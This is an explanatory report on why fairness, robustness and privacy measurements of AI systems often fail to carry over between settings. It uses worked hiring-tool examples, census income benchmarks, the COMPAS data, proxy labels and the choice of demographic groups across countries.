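# Why fairness, robustness and privacy measurements of AI often fail to carry over, and what a shared standard would need to specify

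## What these metrics measure and what it means for a result to transfer

Fairness, robustness and privacy metrics are formulas that turn an AI system's outputs on some data into a number. A fairness metric compares how a system treats different groups of people. A robustness metric compares how well a system works before and after a change in its inputs. A privacy metric either limits in advance what a system can reveal about the people in its training data, or tests what it does reveal. Developers publish these numbers, auditors check them, and regulators and buyers rely on them when deciding whether to accept a system.

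A metric produces a number, called a measurement, only when someone applies it to a particular system, with particular data, groups and conditions. People often quote the number without these details, as a fact about the system alone. This causes trouble when the system moves from the setting where it is tested (the source) to the setting where it is used (the target). A result transfers if it still holds at the target. Many results do not transfer, sometimes for purely arithmetic reasons, even when the system has no defect and the tester made no mistake.

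### An example from each family

British police can search a national database of faces for a match to a photograph. The operator can set a match threshold, which NPL (2025), a test report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, describes as the similarity a stored face must reach before the software lists it as a candidate. If the person in the photograph is not in the database, the software should list no candidates. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives the laboratory's figures for how often the police tool listed one anyway at a lower threshold: 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The fairness finding is that the rates for Asian and Black subjects were at least 100 times the rate for white subjects. These figures apply only to that threshold. A higher one would produce fewer false matches and could also change the gap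 between groups. The Home Office said it had since bought a different algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

The standard robustness example comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to rank image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set by imitating the original collection procedure. Existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the new images. The newer, more accurate models showed smaller drops, which counted against adaptivity, the possibility that researchers had fitted their models to the original test images over years of tuning. The collection details mattered a good deal. On another version of the new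 test set, scored by whether the right label was among a model's five guesses, the 13 leading models lost only 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points.

Privacy measurements are either bounds or tests. Differential privacy is a bound on how much any one unit of training data can change what an observer learns, and a parameter written ε (epsilon) sets the limit. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model that Google trained under such a guarantee. An example of a test is the memorisation rate in Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which is the share of a model's outputs that match its training data. Approximate matches were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones, so the rate depends heavily on what counts as a match. An automatic classifier found no personal information in the memorised outputs, but this means only that the rate was below the report's detection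 thresholds.

### Fairness metrics from a table of counts

The common group fairness metrics are all calculated from one small table. Suppose an employer uses a screening tool to decide whom to interview, and later learns which applicants could do the job. In city one, 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply.

| City one | Qualified, selected | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, selected | Unqualified, rejected |
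|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 50 | 450 |
| Group B | 160 | 40 | 80 | 720 |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome, which here means being qualified. It is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the tool selects. It is 0.8 in both groups (400 of 500 in group A and 160 of 200 in group B). The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the tool selects. It is 0.1 in both groups (50 of 500 in group A and 80 of 800 in group B).

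The selection rate is the number selected divided by the number who applied, regardless of qualification, which gives 0.45 for group A and 0.24 for group B. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so group B's is 0.24/0.45, or 0.53. *The Rules of the City of New York* use the same arithmetic for audits of hiring tools, giving the example that if 40 of 100 Hispanic women get an interview, their selection rate is 40%. For tools that give scores, the rules allow the selection rate to be replaced by a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. A group's scoring rate can therefore change when different people from other groups apply, even if its own scores stay the same.

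Four fairness criteria follow from these quantities. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) formally define three of them in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Ŷ = 1 denotes a favourable decision, Y = 1 a favourable true outcome, and A the group.

- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A) is the same for every group.
- Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A, Y = 1) is the same for every group.
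- Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so the equality must hold for Y = 0 as well.
- Predictive parity looks from the other end. Among the people selected, the share who are qualified, Pr(Y = 1 | A, Ŷ = 1), must be the same for every group.

In city one, the tool satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds. It violates demographic parity because it selects 45% of group A but 24% of group B. It also violates predictive parity because 89% of the people selected from group A are qualified (400 of 450), compared with 67% from group B (160 of 240).

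Hardt and colleagues criticised demographic parity on two grounds. An employer could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selected the same percentage of each. And where base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, whereas equalised odds always permits one. They also pointed out that their own criteria, like demographic parity, depend only on the joint distribution of decision, group and true outcome. Anyone with those three columns of data can compute them without seeing inside the system, but a change in the people can alter the result even when the system stays the same.

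### The same tool in two cities

The employer then uses the tool in city two, where 1,000 people from each group apply. In both groups, the tool again selects 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones. Group A's base rate is still 0.5, but group B's is 0.4, perhaps because a local college trains people for this kind of work. The tool selects 320 of group B's 400 qualified applicants and 60 of its 600 unqualified applicants, for a total of 380.

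| | City one | City two |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, group A / group B | 0.5 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| True positive rate, A / B | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.8 |
| False positive rate, A / B | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Selection rate, A / B | 0.45 / 0.24 | 0.45 / 0.38 |
| Qualified share of those selected, A / B | 0.89 / 0.67 | 0.89 / 0.84 |
| Impact ratio | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Verdict at a pass mark of 0.8 | fail | pass |

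The pass mark of 0.8 comes from the four-fifths rule in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's hiring guidelines (EEOC, 2024). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission is close to withdrawing those guidelines. With that mark, an auditor in city one fails the tool and an auditor in city two passes it, even though both have done the calculation correctly.

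If a group has base rate b, its selection rate is 0.8b + 0.1(1 − b), which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.7b. The tool determines the 0.1 and the 0.7, and the applicants determine b. With group A's base rate at 0.5, the impact ratio reaches 0.8 once group B's base rate reaches about 0.37, without any change to the tool. A better tool would not remove this dependence on base rates. A perfect one would select exactly the qualified people, so its selection rates would equal the base rates, and its impact ratio would be 0.40 in city one (worse than the real tool's) and exactly 0.80 in city two.

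Equalised odds still held after the move because the example assumes it did. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, show that it would carry over if the inputs to the system followed the same distribution at both sites among people of the same group and the same true outcome. Qualified applicants from group B, for instance, would need to have the same mix of CVs in both cities. Gaps in selection rates would carry over if the inputs followed the same distribution within each group as a whole, but a shift in base rates will usually change that distribution.

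Real sites can differ in every respect at once. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on cases from the United States to recognise skin conditions, and its accuracy on US cases differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On cases from Colombia, the largest gap was 12.86 points. The two sets of cases differed in the patients' ages, the frequency of the conditions and the images.

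### Number, ranking and verdict

"The result carried over" can mean that the number, the ranking of several systems, or the pass-or-fail verdict stayed the same. Some of these can stay the same when others change. Between city one and city two, the original tool's impact ratio rose from 0.53 to 0.84, and its verdict changed from fail to pass. Suppose a second tool has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for everyone. Its impact ratio is 0.67 in city one and 0.89 in city two, so it ranks ahead of the original tool in both cities, even though the numbers and verdicts change. For tools whose error rates are the same across groups and cities, the ranking by impact ratio depends only on each tool's false positive rate divided by its true positive rate. It therefore stays the same when base rates change, as long as they still differ between groups.

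This ranking is an odd one to want, though, because the second tool rejects more qualified people than the original and accepts more unqualified ones. Selecting people at random would rank above both, with an expected impact ratio of 1.

Outside fairness, there is decent evidence that models' rankings often carry over better than their scores. On the version of the recreated ImageNet where the 13 leading models lost a point or less, none moved more than one place. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic library records, compared how 24 embedding models (models that turn text into lists of numbers) ranked at identifying subjects. The rank correlation between two collections of real records was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlations between synthetic and real records were lower, at 0.877 and 0.777 in an earlier round with fewer models.

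Model rankings transfer less consistently on medical images. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) ranked models on images from swallowed capsule cameras. The ranking on the source dataset, Kvasir, closely matched the ranking on one outside dataset, Galar, but only weakly matched the ranking on another, CV2024. Even between Kvasir and Galar, one model moved from eighth to second, so a hospital that tested only the top few models from the Kvasir ranking would have missed it. Nobody could have known in advance which outside dataset would agree with Kvasir, so one successful transfer is weak evidence that the next will succeed. All of these rankings are based on task performance, and they give little reason to expect that a fairness ranking would be equally stable.

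Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish such claims by the assumptions needed to infer each one from a measurement. Inferring performance on fresh data of the same kind requires a test set that is independent of the model, properly sampled and large enough. Inferring performance on other datasets requires evidence that results hold up across them, which ImageNet has for rankings but not for scores. A verdict requires more because it recommends an action. The decision rule has to reflect what is useful for the purpose, be fair across subgroups and have no harmful effects on the wider system, and a test score alone cannot establish those things. But a verdict can stay the same when the number changes considerably, provided the number starts far from the pass mark. An impact ratio that falls from 0.97 to 0.88 still passes, while one that falls from 0.81 to 0.79 does not.

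### Whether the number measures fairness at all

The table cannot show whether the tool is fairer in city two, because that depends on what fairness means. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) treats this as a measurement problem familiar to social scientists. Fairness, like socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness, is a construct, which means that people cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from things they can observe. Every such inference rests on assumptions. Construct validity is the degree to which the measurement captures what it is said to measure.

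Jacobs and Wallach distinguish validity from reliability. A measurement is reliable if it stays the same when the construct has not changed. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, and it is hard to believe that the teaching changed that much. The jump in the impact ratio from 0.53 to 0.84 reflects a real difference in who gets interviewed, so it is not a sign of unreliability. Whether that difference is a difference in fairness is a question of validity.

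Jacobs and Wallach's main example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend at the same rate whether they were Black or white. The journalists' criterion is called equalised odds and Northpointe's is called predictive parity. A tool like COMPAS cannot satisfy both when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides disagreed about what fairness is rather than about a technical matter, and that expressing the dispute in mathematics hid this choice between values from the people it affected most.

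Someone who thinks fairness means treating equally qualified people alike will say the tool is equally fair in both cities, while someone who cares about each group's share of the interviews will say it is much fairer in city two. Jacobs and Wallach ask whoever measures fairness to state which understanding the metric expresses. A score quoted as "0.84 for fairness" leaves this out. Some traditions of measurement would also require everyone to agree on one understanding first, but Jacobs and Wallach consider that impractical for such a contested concept.

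A metric's scale can also mislead. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) examined fairness metrics for recommender systems and found that many cannot reach the ends of their nominal scale. If a metric nominally runs from 0 (fairest) to 1 but can only produce values between 0.3 and 0.6, a score of 0.5 looks middling but is poor. Other metrics stayed close to 0 however unfair the recommendations were. Group fairness metrics also could not substitute for individual fairness metrics.

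Anyone who produces a fairness, robustness or privacy measurement, or judges one made elsewhere, needs to examine the test data, the outcome to predict, the groups, and the metric with its pass mark and margin of error. They then need to check the result at the new site, which for a language model includes new languages and uses. For robustness, they also need to know which changes the test covers, and for privacy, what a guarantee or simulated attack covers. Discrimination law, technical standards and audit rules settle only some of these choices.

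## Choosing the test data and the outcome to be predicted

The hiring example started from a table that already recorded who was qualified. In practice, someone has to choose the records and decide which information in them, and what cutoff value, will define "qualified". Machine learning researchers call this outcome the label. The choice of records and label determines much of a fairness result before anyone evaluates a model.

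### The income cut-off in UCI Adult

UCI Adult is a table of 48,842 Americans with 14 facts about each, including age, sex and race. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the table. They traced its records to a US Census Bureau survey from 1994, when the median income was $26,000. The $50,000 cut-off was at the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.

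Someone who answered "below $50,000" every time would be right for about 76% of people overall, 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A standard logistic regression model shows the same pattern, with accuracy of 85% overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. These differences in accuracy mostly reflect how few Black people and women had high incomes in 1994, but an auditor who compared accuracy between groups would conclude that the model served them best.

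To find out how much the results depended on the cut-off, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from census records that give each person's actual income. They varied the cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000 and trained a new model at each value. The models' accuracy changed substantially, and so did the gaps between men and women in selection rates and true positive rates.

They also tried three common methods for equalising selection rates: rewriting the inputs before training, adding a fairness constraint during training, and setting a different score threshold for each group afterwards. Equalising selection rates reduced accuracy much more when the income cut-off was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. A researcher who found only a small loss of accuracy on UCI Adult, which uses the $50,000 cut-off, would therefore have been wrong to expect the same result for the same people at $25,000.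 With the constraint added during training, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the cut-off rose. At the highest cut-offs, so few people counted as high earners that the margins of error were too wide to compare the methods.

The same cut-off also represents a different relative income in different years. Ding and colleagues built a larger set of prediction tasks from recent census surveys, distributed as the software package folktables, and kept the $50,000 cut-off for the income task so that it could replace UCI Adult. About 37% of the people in the 2018 data earned more than that, compared with 24% in 1994. The gap in true positive rates between white and Black people was 11.5 percentage points in the 1994 data and 14.8 in the 2018 data. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that more data and time do not remove disparities by themselves. That seems right, but the two figures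 do not measure a trend well, because $50,000 was a much higher income in 1994.

### The same label in different states

The share of workers who earn more than a fixed sum also varies from place to place. In *Context matters for fairness*, Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022) tabulated the 2019 census data by state. About half of the workers in Massachusetts earned more than $50,000, compared with 28% in Arkansas and 12% in Puerto Rico.

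Ding and colleagues trained models to predict income in one state and tested them in the others. Accuracy could rise or fall in a new state, and so could the gap in selection rates between white and Black people. A model adjusted to give equal selection rates in its home state could give unequal rates elsewhere. The effects of such adjustments still varied when the researchers retrained the models in each state. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others.

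Changing the year of the test data mattered less than changing the place. A model trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its gap in selection rates hardly changed, with or without a fairness method. Ding and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. Those four years included no recession, so the result may not hold over a more turbulent period.

Ghodsi and colleagues compared models trained in one state with a model trained on the whole country except the state under test. The single-state models generally had larger gaps in error rates between racial groups. The Puerto Rico model had a small gap in false negative rates (the share of high earners whom a model misses), but it achieved this by missing high earners. A model that gives almost nobody the favourable prediction fails every group about equally, so it will look fair on a metric that only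 compares groups. Some of the state figures also rest on very little data, such as the Montana dataset, which contained 20 Black people after cleaning.

When an evaluator moves a model between states, the survey and the label stay the same. Hospitals can differ in how they collect data and how they define the label, which makes transfer between them harder to judge.

### One dataset prepared in 61,440 ways

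Even with the dataset and label fixed, an evaluator has to decide how to prepare the data. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) measured the effect of these decisions with multiverse analysis, a technique from psychology. The analyst lists the options for each decision and runs the analysis under every combination.

Their task, taken from folktables, was to predict whether a person under 65 with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance. They varied nine decisions:

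| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Leave race, sex or both out of the inputs | 4 |
| Drop some racial groups from the training data | 5 |
| Rescale numerical inputs | 2 |
| Group ages into bands | 4 |
| Group incomes into bands | 4 |
| Turn categories into numbers | 2 |
| Type of model | 4 |
| Balance the training and test sets by label, race, both or neither | 4 |
| Score threshold for the final decision | 3 |

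Multiplying the options gives 61,440 combinations. Each was scored by its equalised odds difference, which is the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates between the two racial groups that are furthest apart. The scores covered the full range from 0, which means no gap, to 1, the worst possible. Accuracy had a correlation of only 0.19 with the fairness score, so it was a poor guide to which models were unfair.

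The method of splitting the data into training and test sets explained 37.5% of the variation in the scores, and its interaction with the score threshold explained another 31.3%. Model type, which gets far more attention in most projects, appeared among the ten largest effects only in combination with other decisions.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern then held each model fixed and changed only how they tested it. They compared all racial groups or merged the minorities into one, kept or dropped certain groups, and tested on everyone or on a subset such as US citizens or residents of Los Angeles. These choices gave 28 evaluations for each model. For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 on the main evaluation and 0, the best possible score, on another. Someone could therefore make a model look fairer by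 choosing which evaluation to report.

These ranges probably overstate the uncertainty that a careful evaluator faces. The metric uses the worst pair of groups, however small they are, and the smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the training data, so a few people can push a score to an extreme. Some of the scores near 0 may come from models that, like the one from Puerto Rico, missed nearly everyone they should have found. Some of the options are also hard to defend. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern included dropping small racial groups because people do it, but they strongly advise against it. Even so, a much narrower range would still be wide enough to change whether a model is judged fair, because many researchers treat a gap below 0.1 as acceptable.

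### Labels that stand in for something else

An evaluator can move an income cut-off and see how the results change. A label that measures the wrong thing is harder to detect, because every calculation made with it will look normal.

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care programmes. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. The programmes were meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted health care costs. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra care from 17.7% to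 46.5%.

The cause was unequal access to care, which meant that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Average costs do not reveal this, because Black patients in the study were sicker and so cost more per year ($8,442 against $7,540). Dividing these costs by the average number of active chronic illnesses gives roughly $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who tested only its cost predictions would have passed it. The problem appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with a second outcome, taken from diagnoses and laboratory results.

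A proxy label can also rank models in the wrong order. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, give the example of two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Suppose police there make an arrest for one offence in two, compared with one in ten elsewhere. Three past arrests then suggest about 6 offences by the person who lives there and 30 by the other. The person in the heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be arrested again but less likely to offend again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model will therefore improve its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime, in which case a benchmark that uses arrest as its label would rank the worse model first.

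Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general condition under which adding an input to a model trained on a proxy makes it worse at predicting the true outcome. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs already in the model and Z a new input. Suppose that, among people with the same X, Z tends to rise with Y′ but fall with Y, or the reverse. Then a model trained on Y′ predicts Y better without Z, provided that its predictions are linear in Z. Extra inputs do no such harm if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise. Nobody can check the condition from the data alone when the true outcome is missing, as it usually is for crime, so the evaluator has to argue from knowledge of how the police or the hospital produced the records.

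When there are several candidate labels, comparing them is more practical. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for finding the least biased label from a small sample. Its test on the health cost problem used 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as candidate labels. The method still requires someone to have recorded a better label.

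### COMPAS as a benchmark

The data behind the dispute over the COMPAS tool have several of these problems. Journalists at ProPublica collected the records in Broward County, Florida, to audit that one tool. Researchers then adopted the records as a general benchmark for new fairness methods.

The file contains a processing error that went unnoticed for three years. ProPublica wanted to follow each defendant for two years, so it should have left out everyone scored after 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that it had left out only those who were not arrested again and had kept 998 people who were. This raised the two-year reoffending rate in the file from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error did not change the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and it hardly changed the false negative rate, so ProPublica's own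 metrics were almost unaffected. It did distort the share of high-risk defendants who reoffended, which is compared across groups to test predictive parity, the criterion that COMPAS's maker relied on.

Correcting the file would leave deeper problems. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *It's COMPASlicated* that "reoffending" in such data means a new arrest, and that arrests depend on where the police patrol. The outcome is visible only for people a judge released, so the file leaves out detained defendants, and detention rates differ by race. The follow-up period includes arrests after a defendant's case had closed, although the tool was meant here to inform decisions before trial. The record of race is also doubtful. Bao and colleagues cite a study of criminal justice data in which officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they listed as Black.

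Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, add that the file lacks several of the risk factors that COMPAS uses, so a model trained on it is not a copy of the tool. They credit the dataset with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness, but pass on the sound advice not to use it to demonstrate new methods. The file is still useful for studying COMPAS scores in Broward County in 2013 and 2014.

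### Results across many datasets

An obvious response to the fragility of single benchmarks is to use more of them. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets, and paired the datasets with different protected characteristics to create 136 test cases. They ran seven fairness methods and an unadjusted baseline on each case with five random splits, producing 5,440 models.

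No method was consistently the best, and the rankings varied considerably between cases. Methods often changed a score by no more than 0.01. The effect of every method depended on how easily a model could predict the protected characteristic from the other columns. How much differences in base rates mattered varied widely by method. So a developer who picks a method because it won on UCI Adult has learned little about how it will rank on another dataset. Simson and colleagues converted every dataset to a simple yes-or-no format so that all seven methods could run, and they call the results illustrative. Nearly 60% of the datasets in the collection come from the United States, which limits its geographical coverage.

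*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested one method, setting separate score thresholds for each group, in eight evaluations in fields from criminal justice to farm lending. Two of the evaluations used the same law school data, leaving seven independent sources. The method reduced the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 0.05. Those three increases came from only two lending datasets and were small. The largest was from 0.009 to 0.031.

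The failures among the large gaps are more informative. On the COMPAS data, the method appeared to widen the gap for a logistic regression model from 0.545 to 0.714. The test set of 1,235 people included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Without those eight people, the method narrowed the gap from 0.385 to 0.187. Ignoring groups with fewer than 30 test records raised the number of successes from 9 to 13 out of 14. This check shows that the original figures were unreliable, but it doesn't show how the method treats the small groups it excludes.

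Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) show in *RISED* how much a verdict can change when the same test procedure is applied to different datasets. RISED is a set of checks for decision-support systems, mainly medical ones, but they also ran it on three datasets from fairness research. The impact ratio below is the lowest for any protected characteristic they tested. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

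| Dataset | Outcome | AUROC | Lowest impact ratio | Verdict at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Credit risk | 0.655 | 0.92 | pass |
| UCI Adult | Income, 1994 | 0.890 | 0.12 | fail |
| folktables | Income, recent surveys | 0.866 | 0.43 | fail |

The German Credit result does not show that credit models are fairer than income models. The test set had only 200 people, and Bellibatlu and colleagues treat the result as a rough indication. The model was also the closest to guessing, and random selection has an expected impact ratio of 1. The decision would have changed for nearly nine in ten applicants as the score threshold moved across its range. The widely used version of the dataset also contains serious coding mistakes, as Simson and colleagues note.

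The label explains much of the low ratio on UCI Adult. About 12% of Black people earned more than $50,000 in 1994, compared with 24% of everyone, so even a perfect model would have an impact ratio of at most about 0.5. Real models have even lower ratios because they miss more of the high earners in the poorer group. Very small racial groups may have lowered the ratio further. In the newer data, more people are above the cut-off, which tends to raise the ratio. For example, a gap of 10 percentage points gives a ratio of 0.33 when the selection rates are 5% and 15%, but 0.80 when they are 40% and 50%. The three datasets also record different protected characteristics, so the column of lowest ratios does not compare the same groups.

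### What to record, and when to discount a benchmark

An evaluator who wants others to be able to use a result should record at least the following:

- **The source of the records.** This means the place, the dates, who collected them and for what purpose, and who could not appear in them, such as defendants in detention.
- **The exact label.** Where the label comes from cutting a number in two, the record should give the cut-off, the share of each group above it, and the results at a few other cut-offs.
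- **What the label stands for.** *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, written for hospital readmission models, includes the question of whether the prediction target is a suitable proxy for patients' needs or outcomes. The answer should name the people or institutions whose decisions produced the label.
- **Each step of preparation.** This includes dropped rows, merged groups, the treatment of missing values and the split into training and test sets. It also includes any input that contains the answer. Narla had to remove a ratio of family income to the poverty line from the folktables data because it included the income that the model was meant to predict.
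- **The spread of scores under other reasonable choices.** This need not be expensive. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern found that a random 1% of their combinations, about 600 models, identified the most important decisions almost as well as the full set.

Some warning signs are visible without access to the model. A benchmark result deserves little weight if a constant guess does nearly as well as the model for one of the groups, or if the base rates are far from those where the system will operate. It also deserves little weight if the label records how an institution responded to people, such as an arrest or a medical bill, but the system is meant to assess their behaviour or needs. For a hiring tool, such a label usually records whom managers hired or promoted in the past. A tool can match those decisions equally well for every group and still repeat whatever was unfair about them.

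## Defining the groups to be compared

The hiring example used predefined groups A and B. In practice, an evaluator has to decide which characteristics to compare, how many categories each one has, who assigns people to the categories, and whether to test combinations such as women from one ethnic group. Changing any of these choices can change the score, and a choice that works in one country may be useless in another.

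### Categories in different countries

Discrimination law usually supplies the characteristics that define the groups. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) compares the US list with New Zealand's. Both include race, sex, religion, disability and age. US law also covers veteran status and genetic information, and New Zealand's Human Rights Act covers marital status.

After choosing a characteristic to compare, evaluators still have to choose its categories. For race, US evaluators can follow federal standards. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) uses a version of these with six categories: White, Black, Hispanic or Latino, Asian or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and more than one race.

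These categories are of little use in India, where caste, an inherited and ranked social identity, shapes much of a person's life. The US scheme would count both a Brahmin and a Dalit, from opposite ends of the caste hierarchy, as "Asian or Pacific Islander", so an audit that used it could not detect caste discrimination. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities. They concluded that fairness research had mostly studied race and gender as Americans discuss them. Their list of categories for India includes caste, religion, class, ethnicity and disability.

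Even an evaluator who includes caste has to choose a level of detail. India has more than 3,000 castes and subcastes, according to *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025). For affirmative action, the government groups them into Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes, with everyone else in a "general" category. *FairI Tales* (2025), a fairness test for Indian contexts, uses 24 castes, 12 religions and 30 regional identities. The official classes suit a test of whether a system respects India's quotas, but would be too coarse for a test of stereotypes about particular castes.

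The size of a group also depends on its definition. Sambasivan and colleagues put Dalits at 17% of the population, while *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* puts the Scheduled Castes at 25%, a figure that includes some communities besides Dalits. The same test set could therefore match the population under one figure but not the other.

*Beyond Categories of Caste* (2026) objects to treating caste as merely a category. Its first two authors grew up with different caste practices. At family gatherings, one sat with everyone else, while the other often had to sit in a designated spot. Evaluators need categories to calculate selection rates, but the objection is a good reason to report region alongside caste and not to assume that a label means the same treatment everywhere.

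The basic evidence has improved little since 2021. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds no performance data broken down by caste for any system in use in India.

European categories are different again. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) compares students by whether they have a "non-European migration background". Results for that group can't be converted to the six US categories, because the group includes people from several of them.

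### Who assigns people to groups

A person's group label can come from that person, an official record, an observer or a statistical guess, and these sources can disagree. In the COMPAS data, for example, the observers were police officers, who often recorded race inconsistently.

Self-reported data can also be attributed to the wrong person. Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees described household surveys in which the head of the family, usually a man, answered for the women, and the surveyors recorded the answers as the women's own. They also described women who took out and repaid loans in male relatives' names because they expected lenders' scoring to be biased against women. A lender that compared repayment by recorded sex would credit men with some of the women's repayments.

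Observers who sort photographs by skin tone often use the Fitzpatrick scale, which was designed to classify skin by its sensitivity to ultraviolet light. Skin tone is a weaker guide to social groups in India than to race in the West, and interviewees said the scale was not calibrated for the range of Indian skin tones. A face recognition system could therefore have equal error rates across Fitzpatrick types but unequal ones across castes.

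### Disparities hidden in combinations

Suppose an employer's tool screens 1,000 applicants, with 250 in each combination of two sexes and two ethnic groups. It selects these shares:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic group X | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Ethnic group Y | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Both ethnic groups | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Audits by sex and by ethnic group each give an impact ratio of 1. But the tool selects women from group Y half as often as women from group X. The lowest ratio among the four combinations of sex and ethnic group is 0.5, below the pass mark of 0.8.

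In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Kearns, Neel and colleagues named the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one side, but it can arise without intent. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises later experiments in which Kearns and colleagues found that common fairness methods often equalised results for each characteristic but left substantial gaps between combinations of characteristics.

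They propose auditing a large class of subgroups at once. For a subgroup g, let α(g) be its share of the population and β(g) the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate. A system passes at tolerance γ if α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ for every subgroup in the class. Each combination in the table has α = 0.25 and β = 0.15, for a product of 0.0375, so the tool fails at a tolerance of 0.01.

Weighting each gap by group size makes the audit feasible with limited data. With d yes-or-no characteristics there are 2^d possible subgroups, but the number of records needed to estimate all the weighted gaps grows only in proportion to d. However, the weighting makes small groups count for very little. If a tool with the same overall selection rate of 45% selected nobody from a group that made up 1% of applicants, the weighted gap would be 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045, and the tool would pass at a threshold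 of 0.01. A standard that adopted this definition would need a separate rule for small minorities.

The search can also take a lot of computation, because eighteen characteristics give 262,144 subgroups. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfair subgroup is essentially the same task as predicting the system's decisions from protected characteristics alone. In the table, someone who always guesses "rejected" is right 55% of the time, and knowing only an applicant's sex or only their ethnic group does not help. Knowing both raises the figure to 65%, which reveals the disparity. No known method solves this prediction task quickly in every case, but ordinary learning algorithms often do well enough. Kearns and colleagues used them to audit and train models on a crime dataset with 18 protected characteristics.

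The evaluator has to specify the class of subgroups in advance. Any imperfect system is "unfair" to the set of people it misclassified, so an unrestricted search will always find such a group.

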